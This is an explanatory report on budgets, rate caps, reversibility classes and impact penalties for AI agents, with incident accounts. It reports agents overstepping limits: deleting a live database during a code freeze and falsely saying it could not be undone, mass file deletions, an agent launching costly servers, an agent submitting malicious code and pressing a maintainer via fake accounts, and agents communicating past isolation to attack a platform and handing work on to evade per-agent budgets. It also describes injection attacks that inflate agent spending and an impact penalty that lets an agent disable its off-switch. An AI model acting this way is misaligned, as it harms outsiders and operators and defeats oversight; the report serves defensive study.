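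Caution holds back a reliable new agent, which has to work with a small budget until it has a track record. If the system trusts an agent too much, the operator pays for the wasted calls, and outsiders may suffer any other damage. A person can withdraw the extra allowance after an error, but this doesn't prevent the first error.

### The Bounded Autonomy defence

Attackers can exploit an adaptive budget by making a task appear to need more resources. Chen and colleagues designed *Bounded Autonomy*, published in November 2026, to prevent this. An attacker may control what the agent reads, but not the budget system.

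A trusted program divides each task into fixed subtasks before the agent starts. It bases their budgets on earlier runs without attacks, for the same model and kind of work:

1. For every completed subtask, calculate the smallest starting balance that would have been enough.
2. Take the largest such balance in each task, and find the value that covers 95% of the training tasks.
3. Adjust this value according to how far similar estimates missed on tasks left out of the calculation.
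4. When a new subtask starts, take the larger of this figure and the most its first call could use, and add 2%.

The starting balance has to cover reservations as well as actual use. Suppose a subtask makes three calls that use 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000 tokens, and the system reserves 20,000 before each one. The subtask uses 18,000 tokens in total, but it needs a starting balance of 31,000 because it has already used 11,000 before the third call, when the system must reserve another 20,000.

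Each subtask receives its budget once, and retrying, restarting or renaming the agent doesn't renew it. If the calculated budget would exceed a higher-level limit, the system refuses the subtask instead of silently reducing its budget. These rules protect against manipulation during the run, but the estimates can still be too low for an unusual task or out of date after a tool changes. With the settings in the paper, the third step needs at least 19 training tasks, but the smallest of the five areas tested had only three.

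The gateway reserves tokens before each model call, adjusts the total to match actual use afterwards, and checks every result before it reaches the agent. The trusted program determines whether a subtask is finished by checking the underlying records, such as an order database, so a false claim from the agent or a tool is not enough to mark it complete. It then passes a short set of facts to the next subtask and removes the old conversation, which keeps misleading text from building up.

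If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the system may try to recover it. All recovery attempts share a reserve of 10% of the task's total token budget, and there can be at most three. An attacker may be able to trigger a recovery, but can't make the reserve larger.

Chen and colleagues tested the defence on 127 customer service and similar tasks. The comparison agent had the same subtasks and the same fixed limits on steps and time, but no limit on tokens. These are the results with Qwen3.8-Flash under the strongest version of each attack:

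| Condition | Tokens per task, comparison agent | Tokens per task, with the defence | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | None |
| Misleading text that stays in the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 percentage points |
| Oversized tool results | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −3 percentage points |
| False error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 percentage points |

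The defence saved the most when tools returned oversized results, which a step limit does little to restrict. It saved much less when they returned false errors. The pattern was similar with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where the defence saved about 74% for oversized results. The attacker could still do harm, because the defence sometimes avoided a large bill by leaving the user's task unfinished.

Averaged over attack strengths, the agent completed 21% to 31% of tasks without recovery, depending on the attack, and 55% to 64% with it. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing a strict token cap alone, and it suggests that such a cap would stop many tasks that the agent could finish with a small second allowance. But it doesn't show how an ordinary agent with a simple token cap would have done. The short handovers and size limits on tool results may also account for some of the savings.

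### Combining fixed and adaptive limits

The usual combination is an adaptive allowance under a fixed ceiling. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) built a proxy that limits how many requests a group of agents can send at once. The proxy raises the limit by 0.5 when responses are fast enough and halves it when they are slow or return errors, keeping it between a minimum and a maximum. Each agent also has a fixed token budget, with a warning at 85% and a stop at 100%.

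In a test with simulated agents and a simulated model provider, all 11 agents finished when the proxy had every part in place. One failed when only the adaptive limit was removed, and seven failed when only automatic retries were removed. In another test of the same scenario, two agents failed even with the complete proxy, so the single failure is very weak evidence that the adaptive limit helped.

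Gao and Peng provide better evidence for a combination because they tested staged limits against fixed caps with the same maximum. CONCUR's comparison with fixed numbers of agents is also direct, but it covers only one workload. AWS recommends slowing spending under a hard cutoff, but doesn't report testing this against the cutoff alone. None of these comparisons included an attacker who tried to manipulate the signal. The *Bounded Autonomy* test included one, but its comparison agent had no token cap.

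Most operators can sensibly give an agent a small first allowance, one extension and a fixed ceiling that neither the agent nor the reviewer can raise. The operator can set the ceiling at the most they are willing to lose on a single run, so the run can't exceed that amount even if the reviewer is wrong or is deceived.

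## Can a budget limit changes to the world?

A ceiling on dollars or calls limits what a run costs the operator but does little to limit what the agent changes. Some engineers therefore cap the number of deletions and other disruptive actions. Researchers have also tried to measure an agent's whole effect on its surroundings and to make the agent avoid large effects.

### Two hundred workloads in 90 seconds

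In the conference talk *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, Malhotra (2026) describes an accident at Anthropic, where Malhotra works on the systems that test and merge code. (The token in the title is an access credential.) An agent was deleting workloads, or computing jobs on a shared cluster, that it believed nobody needed any more. One step in building its selection returned nothing, so the command ran without a filter and matched every workload. It deleted about 200 in 90 seconds, which affected the work of about 20 engineers. Some were long training runs that may have had no saved checkpoint, so the permanent loss is unknown.

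The agent was using Malhotra's credential, which permitted all those deletions. A spending cap would probably not have helped either, because deleting a workload costs almost nothing. Removing the agent's permission to delete would have prevented the accident, but a person would then have to do every legitimate deletion.

A neighbouring team responded by capping deletions. The cluster now accepts only a fixed number per hour for each kind of resource and each namespace (a named section of the cluster). The allowance refills over time, as in a token bucket, so routine cleanup needs no approval. People can bypass the cap in exceptional cases, but the bypass doesn't work inside an agent's session, so the agent has to ask a person to run the command.

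Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the agent after a few tens of workloads, but that depends on how the workloads were spread across namespaces. Suppose the cap is 10 deletions an hour in each namespace. If all 200 workloads share one namespace, the agent deletes 10 and the cluster refuses the other 190 deletions. If 20 engineers each have a namespace with 10 workloads, the agent can delete all 200 without exceeding any namespace's cap. An operator can prevent this with a second cap on the agent's total deletions across all namespaces.

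### Mistakes that people notice

Malhotra's team also distinguishes actions by whether anyone would notice a mistake. Its agent may switch a skipped software test back on, but only the engineer on call may tell the system to skip one. If the agent wrongly switches on a test, the test fails visibly and a person can easily skip it again. But a bug could reach the company's users if the agent wrongly skipped a test, because every check might still pass.

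Before letting an agent act alone, Malhotra also asks whether the agent could undo the action by itself and how much damage a mistake would do. If the agent can undo it and the possible damage is acceptable, the system only logs the action. Otherwise, a second person has to approve it. For example, an agent may turn on a new feature for test systems and the company's own staff, watch for bug reports, and turn the feature off again. Releasing the feature to customers requires a separate credential that the agent doesn't hold.

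Some problems are visible only in an agent's total number of actions. Another of the team's agents opens an investigation whenever a test job fails. One morning it opened far more investigations per hour than normal, which triggered an alert to the on-call engineer. Each investigation looked reasonable, but dozens of jobs had failed with the same error because of a single infrastructure fault. The team added an instruction to look for a shared cause first, and the agent followed it when the pattern recurred. Malhotra says a one-sentence instruction like this works about 80% of the time. That may be good enough to reduce duplicate investigations, but it is far too unreliable to protect other people's workloads.

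### Names the agent cannot change

Every cap or alert depends on identifying whose actions to count. If an agent supplies its own name, it can use up the allowance for "Sachin" and continue as "Sachin two", much as a spammer can get around a crawler's per-site cap by using free hostnames.

In Malhotra's design, a proxy holds the real credentials and adds the agent's identity to every outgoing call. When the agent starts a job, the cluster labels the job with that identity. Any further jobs it starts inherit the label, so an agent can't renew its allowance by handing work to them. The proxy can also add a session number, which helps people find the session causing a problem. But a separate cap on each session would reset with every new session, as Docker's budgets do.

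Anthropic has described a similar risk in its hosted agents. An earlier design ran the code that Claude wrote in the same container as the credentials. An attacker who tricked Claude into reading the credentials could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

All this comes from one practitioner's account. Malhotra doesn't report how many accidents happened before and after the changes, and nobody ran the same agents with and without each safeguard. A working cap of 10 would stop the eleventh deletion, but it is much less clear how often the alerts and approvals prevent damage.

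### Limits weighted by reversibility

A count can give more weight to actions that are harder to undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' tool calls into five classes and suggest a policy for each:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify someone |
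| R2 | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit approval |

An operator could extend the budget in the third row to cover several kinds of action by giving each one a weight. If the agent takes n₁ actions of weight w₁, n₂ of weight w₂ and so on, the limit is

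w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … ≤ B.

Suppose the budget B is 20 points an hour, editing a file with a saved copy uses 1 point, and making a booking with a small cancellation fee uses 5. In an hour, the agent can make 20 edits, or 4 bookings, or 10 edits and 2 bookings. This kind of budget works poorly for irreversible actions. If deleting the only copy of a database used 20 points, the agent could delete one every hour. Such actions need separate approval, however many points remain.

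The suggested budget would cover few tools. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools, of which 203 change something. Only 18 of those belong to R2, while 154 belong to R3 or R4. The classifications are also uncertain. One of them, with help from an AI system, reviewed 148 of the classifications, agreed with 75, and made 67 stricter and 6 milder.

Asking a person to approve every action at R2 or above would interrupt them often. Using records of 1,209 harmless runs with an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Waghmare and Sufi calculated that their system would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per run, or for more than a fifth of all calls. The calculation assumed no budget for R2 actions, so it doesn't show how many of those interruptions a budget would prevent.

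An action that is easy to undo immediately may be hard to undo later, because undoing it can destroy work that others have done since. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the agent's saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the two sets of changes kept the colleague's work, but it had to leave the decision to a person when both edits affected the same line. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added, although the database then looked exactly as it had at the start.

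Reversibility also depends on the setting. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1. The ratio depends on the task's tools, and an operator can calculate it before the agent starts. But Waghmare and Sufi found that the same tool call, closing a browser tab, can be reversible in one browser and not in another. Reopening the tab recovered unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered text from a rich-text editor.

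A strict rule against irreversible actions can also stop an agent from doing its job. For *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) wrote out by hand how an agent could reverse each action in three kinds of customer service. Their system looks for a way to undo a proposed action and scores every step of the recovery from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a refund with a fee scores less, and an irreversible step scores 0. The action's overall score is the lowest of its step scores, so easy steps can't make up for an impossible one. The system blocks any action that scores below 0.80.

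Kang and colleagues tested six models. In airline service, four of them gained 0.11 to 0.18 in average reward, which the test scores from 0 to 1. But across all three kinds of service, average reward improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and service. In retail, one larger model's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. A likely reason is that customers often want changes that are hard to undo. The reward measures completed tasks, so it doesn't measure how much harm the system prevented.

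### Relative reachability

Lists of tools and classes cover only the changes that somebody thought of. Before language-model agents became common, researchers looked for a general measure of impact that needed no such list. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. An agent that earns reward only for crossing a room has no reason to avoid breaking a vase in its path.

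Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many possible states of the world an action puts out of reach. They compare the current state with a baseline, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. If there are N possible states, the penalty is

(1 ÷ N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0),

where the sum covers every state s. In the simplest version, R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. Another version gives a lower value to states that take longer to reach.

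Suppose a folder holds 200 files, and the agent can delete files but not restore them. From the full folder, the agent can reach every combination of present and missing files. Deleting one file puts half of those combinations permanently out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. A second deletion removes half of what is left, and the penalty rises to 0.75. After k deletions it is

1 − (1/2)ᵏ.

Ten deletions give a penalty of 0.999, and the other 190 add almost nothing. An earlier measure, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, gave the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability distinguishes those two cases, but in this example it barely distinguishes ten deletions from 200. A simple count of deletions distinguishes ten from 200 much better.

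The measure also treats all states as equally important. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. They acknowledge that the exact calculation is impractical outside very small environments. The folder alone has 2²⁰⁰ possible states, a number with 61 digits.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the count of reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals. These are extra goals that the agent doesn't pursue but should remain about as able to pursue as before. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives action a in state s the penalty

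Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|.

Here Qᵢ is how much reward the agent could expect to earn for auxiliary goal i after taking the action, if it then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent maximises

task reward − λ × Penalty ÷ Scale,

where Scale is the sum of the Q values for doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

For example, an agent has to free space on a shared disk, and its designer has chosen three auxiliary goals. The goal columns show invented Q values.

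| Action | Repeat last month's analysis | Start a new experiment | Write a usage report | Penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Archive old files | 7 | 5 | 8 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 0.8 |
| Delete old files | 0 | 6 | 4 | 8 + 2 + 4 = 14 | 1.0 |

The scale is 8 + 4 + 8 = 20. With λ = 0.5, archiving is worth 0.8 − 0.5 × 2 ÷ 20 = 0.75 and deleting is worth 1.0 − 0.5 × 14 ÷ 20 = 0.65, so the agent archives the files. With λ = 0.1, the values are 0.79 and 0.93, so it deletes the files. The choice switches from deleting to archiving at λ = 1/3. Above λ = 8, the agent does nothing.

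The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so it adds a point for archiving, which makes the new experiment easier. If it counted only losses, an agent could disable its own off-switch without penalty, since staying switched on makes it better able to pursue almost any goal.

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five tiny grid worlds, with auxiliary goals chosen at random. An agent using the method with a perfect model of its world avoided the side effect in all five. An agent using relative reachability, with the settings they chose, failed in two. It disabled an off-switch in one and put a rescued vase back in danger in the other. A version of attainable utility preservation without a model of the world also failed the off-switch test.

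### SafeLife and the agents of 2026

The next tests used a larger game, introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). Its puzzles are based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread according to simple rules. Ordinary agents learned to score well but caused large side effects.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) added the penalty to an agent in four SafeLife tasks, using a single auxiliary goal that a program had generated from random exploration. Damage to green patterns counted as a side effect if the task gave the agent no reason to touch them.

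| Task | Side effects, compared with the same agent without the penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, with more green cells to avoid | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

The penalty therefore reduced damage in every task, usually without reducing reward. But the agents were tested on the same levels they had trained on. In another experiment, side effects tended to increase as the number of levels grew, although they remained lower than without the penalty. The penalty's strength also had to be set carefully. At five times the usual final λ, the agent became more cautious, and at higher settings it stopped moving.

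SafeLife agents had about ten possible moves and a clear way to do nothing. A language-model agent can write any email or command, and nobody has reliable Q values for estimating how each one would affect every other goal. Recent work on such agents mostly measures side effects by comparing the agent's actions with what the user authorised.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program compared the agent's actions with each task's list of permitted changes. In one task, a user asks the agent to reply to a customer, and the agent may wrongly also comment on a related internal ticket.

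Agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Across models, the rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Across types of request, it was highest for ambiguous ones, at 38.8%, where the agent should have asked a question before changing anything. Newer models have since replaced most of the 11 tested, so current rates may differ. People can disagree about what a request permits, but human reviewers supported the program's judgement on 72 of the 78 changes where they reached a clear majority.

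These figures show that a limit on the number of actions can do little about small mistakes. The 337 affected runs contained 421 unauthorised changes, an average of 1.25 each, all under a cap of 16 steps. A cap low enough to block one extra email would often block the email the user wanted. Asking for confirmation worked better. In a test with three models, it reduced the share of runs with unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but it also reduced the share of runs that met the goal by 13 to 17 percentage points.

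Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation for language-model agents. Instead of auxiliary goals, they use several overseers, which may be smaller models or simple programs. Each overseer scores a proposed action and a safe alternative, such as doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences between those scores. Its strength changes after each action:

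new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α).

The loss is 1 if the action broke a rule and 0 if it didn't, α is the violation rate the operator will accept, and η sets how fast λ adjusts. With α = 0.05 and η = 1, a violation raises λ by 0.95 and each safe action lowers it by 0.05, so 19 safe actions cancel one violation. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, violation rates were close to the chosen targets.

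This rule removes the need to guess λ in advance, but somebody has to detect the violations. If an agent wrongly skips a software test and nobody notices, the system records a safe action and relaxes the penalty.

### What would have happened otherwise

Impact measures need a baseline, and each common choice can produce strange behaviour. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may try to stop people from changing things. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a small simulated sushi restaurant. The agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating the sushi would have been irreversible.

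Comparing the present with a world in which the agent never acted avoids that problem but can encourage the agent to undo its own work. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as impact and adds to the penalty. After collecting its reward, the agent can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

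The usual solution is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent avoided offsetting under every penalty that used this baseline. To count delayed damage, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, the method has to simulate what happens next. This simulation is easy in a grid world but hard in a company's email system.

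Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that some offsetting is useful. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it, or the wind may knock over a vase inside. The step-by-step baseline penalizes the agent for the predicted damage when it opens the door, but doesn't remove the penalty when it closes the door. Lindner and colleagues consider the problem unsolved, because a measure would have to separate the purpose of a task from the steps that led to it.

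Doing nothing may also be dangerous, for example when the agent is driving a car. A designer can choose a safer default, such as staying in the lane, but has to choose one for each kind of work. For most office tasks, doing nothing is a reasonable default.

### Which goals to protect

Turner and colleagues argue that preserving an agent's ability to pursue random goals would protect things people care about, because goals overlap. Breaking a machine interferes with almost everything anyone might want to make with it, including goals that the designer forgot to mention. In one grid world, preserving the agent's ability to pursue five random goals was enough to stop it from pushing a crate into a corner. But this argument is weaker for harms that affect few other goals. For example, sending a private document to the wrong person may leave the agent just as able to do all its other work.

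The size of a change also doesn't show whether the change is bad. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant with a penalty on the total mass of its waste. An agent may choose a process that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. It would also have a reason to avoid beneficial side effects, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air.

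Designers can choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value, but this brings back part of the problem the method was supposed to avoid. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) defines side effects by how well the agent could carry out possible future tasks. It leaves open which tasks to include and suggests learning them from human feedback. An office manager could probably name some useful tasks, such as restoring last week's records, more easily than they could list every action that might prevent them.

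### A price or a cap

Attainable utility preservation penalizes impact but doesn't limit the total, as a deletion cap does. Suppose an agent gains some value from deleting each useless file and receives a penalty of 1 per deletion. It deletes every file that is worth more than 1 to delete. If there are 20 such files this week and 5,000 next week, it deletes them all. A weekly cap of 20 would limit it to 20 deletions in each week.

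The penalty works better than the cap if all 5,000 files are useless, but worse if the agent has misjudged them. Krakovna and colleagues preferred a penalty because a fixed rule can forbid necessary changes. For example, an agent that must never do anything irreversible can't break eggs to make an omelette, even if its user wants one.

For any one set of files, a suitable penalty per deletion can produce the same result as a cap. If deleting a file is worth more than 1 for exactly 20 files, a penalty of 1 has the same effect as a cap of 20. Lindner and colleagues describe λ as a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty at which a penalised problem has the same solution as one with a fixed limit. But the right penalty changes with the files, and an operator usually can't calculate it in advance.

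Setting the right penalty for an action also requires predicting its effects correctly. The cleanup agent at Anthropic apparently expected to delete a small group of unwanted workloads, so a penalty based on that expectation would have been far too low. The cluster's counter could block deletions as they arrived, whatever the agent expected.

### Limits on an average

Reinforcement learning also has a standard way to include a limit, the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its possible states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next and the rewards. The constrained version adds a cost c to each step and a limit d. The agent looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that will

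maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + …] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d.

E is the expected value, meaning the average over many runs under that policy. Eitan Altman published a book on this approach in 1999. Turner and colleagues mention the approach but object that designers can't list every constraint in advance. Caps have the same problem, since a limit on deletions doesn't restrict emails.

For an operator, the average is a more immediate problem. Suppose each deletion costs 1 and d is 10. A policy that deletes nothing in 99% of runs and 500 files in the other 1% has an expected cost of

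0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 500 = 5.

That is only half the limit, so the constraint permits it.

| Policy | Average per run | Most in one run | Average limit of 10 | Hard cap of 10 per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deletions every time | 10 | 10 | Permits it | Permits it |
| 12 deletions every time | 12 | 12 | Rules it out | Stops each run at 10 |
| 1% chance of 500, otherwise none | 5 | 500 | Permits it | Stops the bad runs at 10 |

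If the limit is an average of 10 deleted files per run, it rules out a policy that always deletes 12 but permits one that occasionally deletes 500. It does restrict how often such large losses can happen, because the chance of 500 or more deletions in a run can't exceed 10 ÷ 500, or 2%. That still allows an average of up to 20 such losses in 1,000 runs.

The target rate that Overman and Bayati use has the same weakness. If every violation counts as 1, an agent that wrongly deletes one file in 5% of its actions meets the same target as an agent that wrongly deletes 500 files equally often.

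A designer can express a hard cap in this framework by changing the cost. To cap deletions at 10 files, the designer assigns a cost of 1 to any run that deletes more than 10 files and 0 to any other run, then sets d to zero. Because the cost is never negative, its average can be zero only if the probability of exceeding the cap is also zero. But a trained agent may not satisfy this constraint exactly, so the operator still needs a counter outside the agent, as with token budgets.

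## What harm gets through when every limit is kept?

A counter outside the agent can limit each run to ten deletions or two dollars of spending, but the harm still depends on what the agent deletes and what it uses the money to start. In several incidents from 2025 and 2026, agents caused or attempted serious harm through actions that an ordinary cap would have allowed. Nobody has published a rerun of these incidents with different limits, so we can only infer what a cap would have done from the published accounts.

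### One action can be enough

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. After nine days, he told the agent to freeze the code. It then erased his database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a reposted press article. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the database was live and that Replit's chief executive responded publicly. Lemkin also complained that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

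That instruction is the only relevant limit in these accounts, and apparently nothing outside the model enforced it. A budget for money, calls or minutes would almost certainly not have prevented the deletion, because one short command can erase a database. A limit of one deletion a day would have allowed it too. A limit of zero would have worked, but that amounts to removing the agent's permission to delete. During a freeze, an operator can do this directly by giving the agent a credential that can read the live database but not change it.

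Replit recovered the data. Lemkin had believed the agent's message that it couldn't undo the deletion. But as the news site The Stack points out, Replit's documentation described a way to restore an application and its database to an earlier checkpoint.

A similar case followed in April 2026. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote that an AI agent had destroyed three months of customer data in nine seconds, a time that Mallett (2026) also gives in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reports that Crane blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others, while many people online blamed Crane. An agent limited to one call a second could still make nine calls in nine seconds, and a person watching the screen would hardly have had time to react.

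A cap works much better when the damage is made up of many small losses. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its title. A junction is a folder that leads to another folder elsewhere on the machine, much like the "spider" folder that sent Gomes and Silva's crawler back to the top of a site. An agent that treats a junction as an ordinary folder may delete files far outside the folder it meant to clear.

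The agent was deleting nearly 480 files a second. A token bucket that holds 20 deletions and refills at ten an hour would have refused the twenty-first file almost at once, but only if it counted files rather than commands.

### Costs outside the counted unit

DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise the technology that runs the internet's backbone. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a first-hand account of an agent that tried to join it. On 9 May 2026 the agent asked the administrators to register it so that it could build an index of the network. It said that its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories, and that its user's AWS access key would expire the following week. The administrators told it to read the registration guide.

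According to InfoQ's summary of the AWS side, the operator had given the agent full access and a deadline. The agent chose five large servers, each with a 22.5-gigabit-per-second connection, along with other paid services. It then applied its setup file repeatedly, creating duplicates of the whole arrangement. About a day later, the operator noticed $6,531.30 in charges on a credit card. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

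The figures are less certain than their precision suggests. Kelly, who writes for the software vendor Waxell, points out that outsiders can't check the original registration request or the email that reported the bill. The story therefore rests on Lan Tian's account and on what the operator told the network. *How to Give Your AI Agent a Budget* (Spiro, 2026) calls the bill "verified", which seems too strong.

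The agent had a deadline and a rule against writing code, which it kept at first by asking other people to write the code. Neither limit covered the servers. A budget for model tokens would have done almost nothing to limit the bill, because requesting a large server takes no more text than requesting a small one. A step limit probably wouldn't have helped either. Spiro thinks registering with DN42 should take fewer than 20 steps, but an agent can start five servers in far fewer.

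A budget based on AWS's billing data would have used the right unit, but because that data is delayed, the budget might not have taken effect any sooner than the operator acted. InfoQ quotes the AWS consultant Tobias Schmidt, who recommends a rule that prevents an agent's account from starting expensive types of server, with an alert if anyone tries to start a large one. Such a rule makes a cap on the number of servers much more useful. If the agent can start at most ten servers, and only ones that cost $5 a month, they can add no more than $50 to the monthly bill, excluding charges for data and other services.

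Alerts can leave out costs in the same way. AWS Cost Anomaly Detection warns customers about unusual spending, but its documentation says it does not monitor other companies' products, including Claude models used through AWS. A customer who relies on it may get no warning when spending on those models surges. AWS directs these customers to a separate budgeting tool that includes the charges.

A budget for the operator's money also leaves out harm to other people. DN42 lets members scan the network to check which services each machine offers, but Lan Tian explains that members usually announce a scan first, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable request rate. The agent planned to scan the network at 20 gigabits a second, though most of the machines on it are small rented servers. Members also spent time answering the agent, arguing about it and, in one case, trying to catch it in a "tarpit",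 a trap that feeds a bot endless material. They later banned the agent and adopted a rule that only real people could take part.

### Small acts that harm outsiders

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was testing agents' hacking ability on simulated networks when some of them began to act against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. In October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) confirmed that the attempt had caused no real-world harm.

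Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), but that rate should not be expected in ordinary use because the test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse. Some of the instructions also contained an error that led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules.

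The agents stayed inside the boundary AISI had enforced. They ran on isolated machines, and none tried to break out or attack AISI's own systems. They did the harm through internet access that AISI had given them for downloading tools. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because such an instruction had not seemed necessary before.

A cap on the number of outside actions would probably have been a weak defence, because the affected runs averaged fewer than two by AISI's count. One counted action may involve several messages or requests, so a tight limit might have interrupted some actions. But a single message containing harmful code can do damage if the recipient runs it.

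A time limit might have done more. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours, so an eight-hour limit would have stopped it less than a quarter of the way through. The wider effort might still have continued, because one agent left accounts and other material online with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them.

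AISI is now building tighter network controls and a monitoring system that can block actions during a test. Network rules could, for example, let an agent download software but not post anything. If the agent has a legitimate reason to write to a stranger, a person can read the message first. In July the maintainer was the final barrier, and AISI acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

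If an operator saves a reviewer's time by relying on the agent to flag actions that could hurt someone, the agent may fail to flag some of them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

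These results suggest that asking the model a separate question before each outside action might catch some attacks, since it often answered correctly when asked. But a program outside the agent would have to ask the question and block the action, because the agent often went ahead even when it knew about the harm.

### Many agents that each stay small

A cap on each agent also does little to limit what a group can do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack.

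These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. That is roughly 58 per agent, or about 12 a day, which would not look unusual in the record of a single run.

The agents had individual limits. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that one agent, as its computing budget ran down, handed its work to a new agent with more resources. In such a case, each agent can stay within its budget while their joint project continues beyond what any one budget would allow.

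If 1,200 agents may each take 50 actions, they can take 60,000 in total. Per-agent rate limits add up in the same way. The table uses a token bucket that holds 20 actions and refills at 10 an hour.

| Limit on each agent | 1 agent | 700 agents | 1,200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 actions in total | 50 | 35,000 | 60,000 |
| Token bucket, first hour | 30 | 21,000 | 36,000 |
| Token bucket, first 24 hours | 260 | 182,000 | 312,000 |

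An operator who wants to limit the whole group to 6,000 actions could give each of the 1,200 agents five, but that may be too few for any of them to finish. A shared counter is more flexible, because each agent can still have a cap of 50 and the counter blocks further actions once the group reaches 6,000. The counter has to check the total and reserve the action in one step, or two agents could both find one action left and both take it.

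A shared limit on total actions may still be too loose. Suppose an operator runs 20,000 agents and each needs about 50 actions for legitimate work, so the limit has to be about a million. If 1,200 of these agents use their 50 actions for something else, they account for only 6% of the total, and the total stays within the limit.

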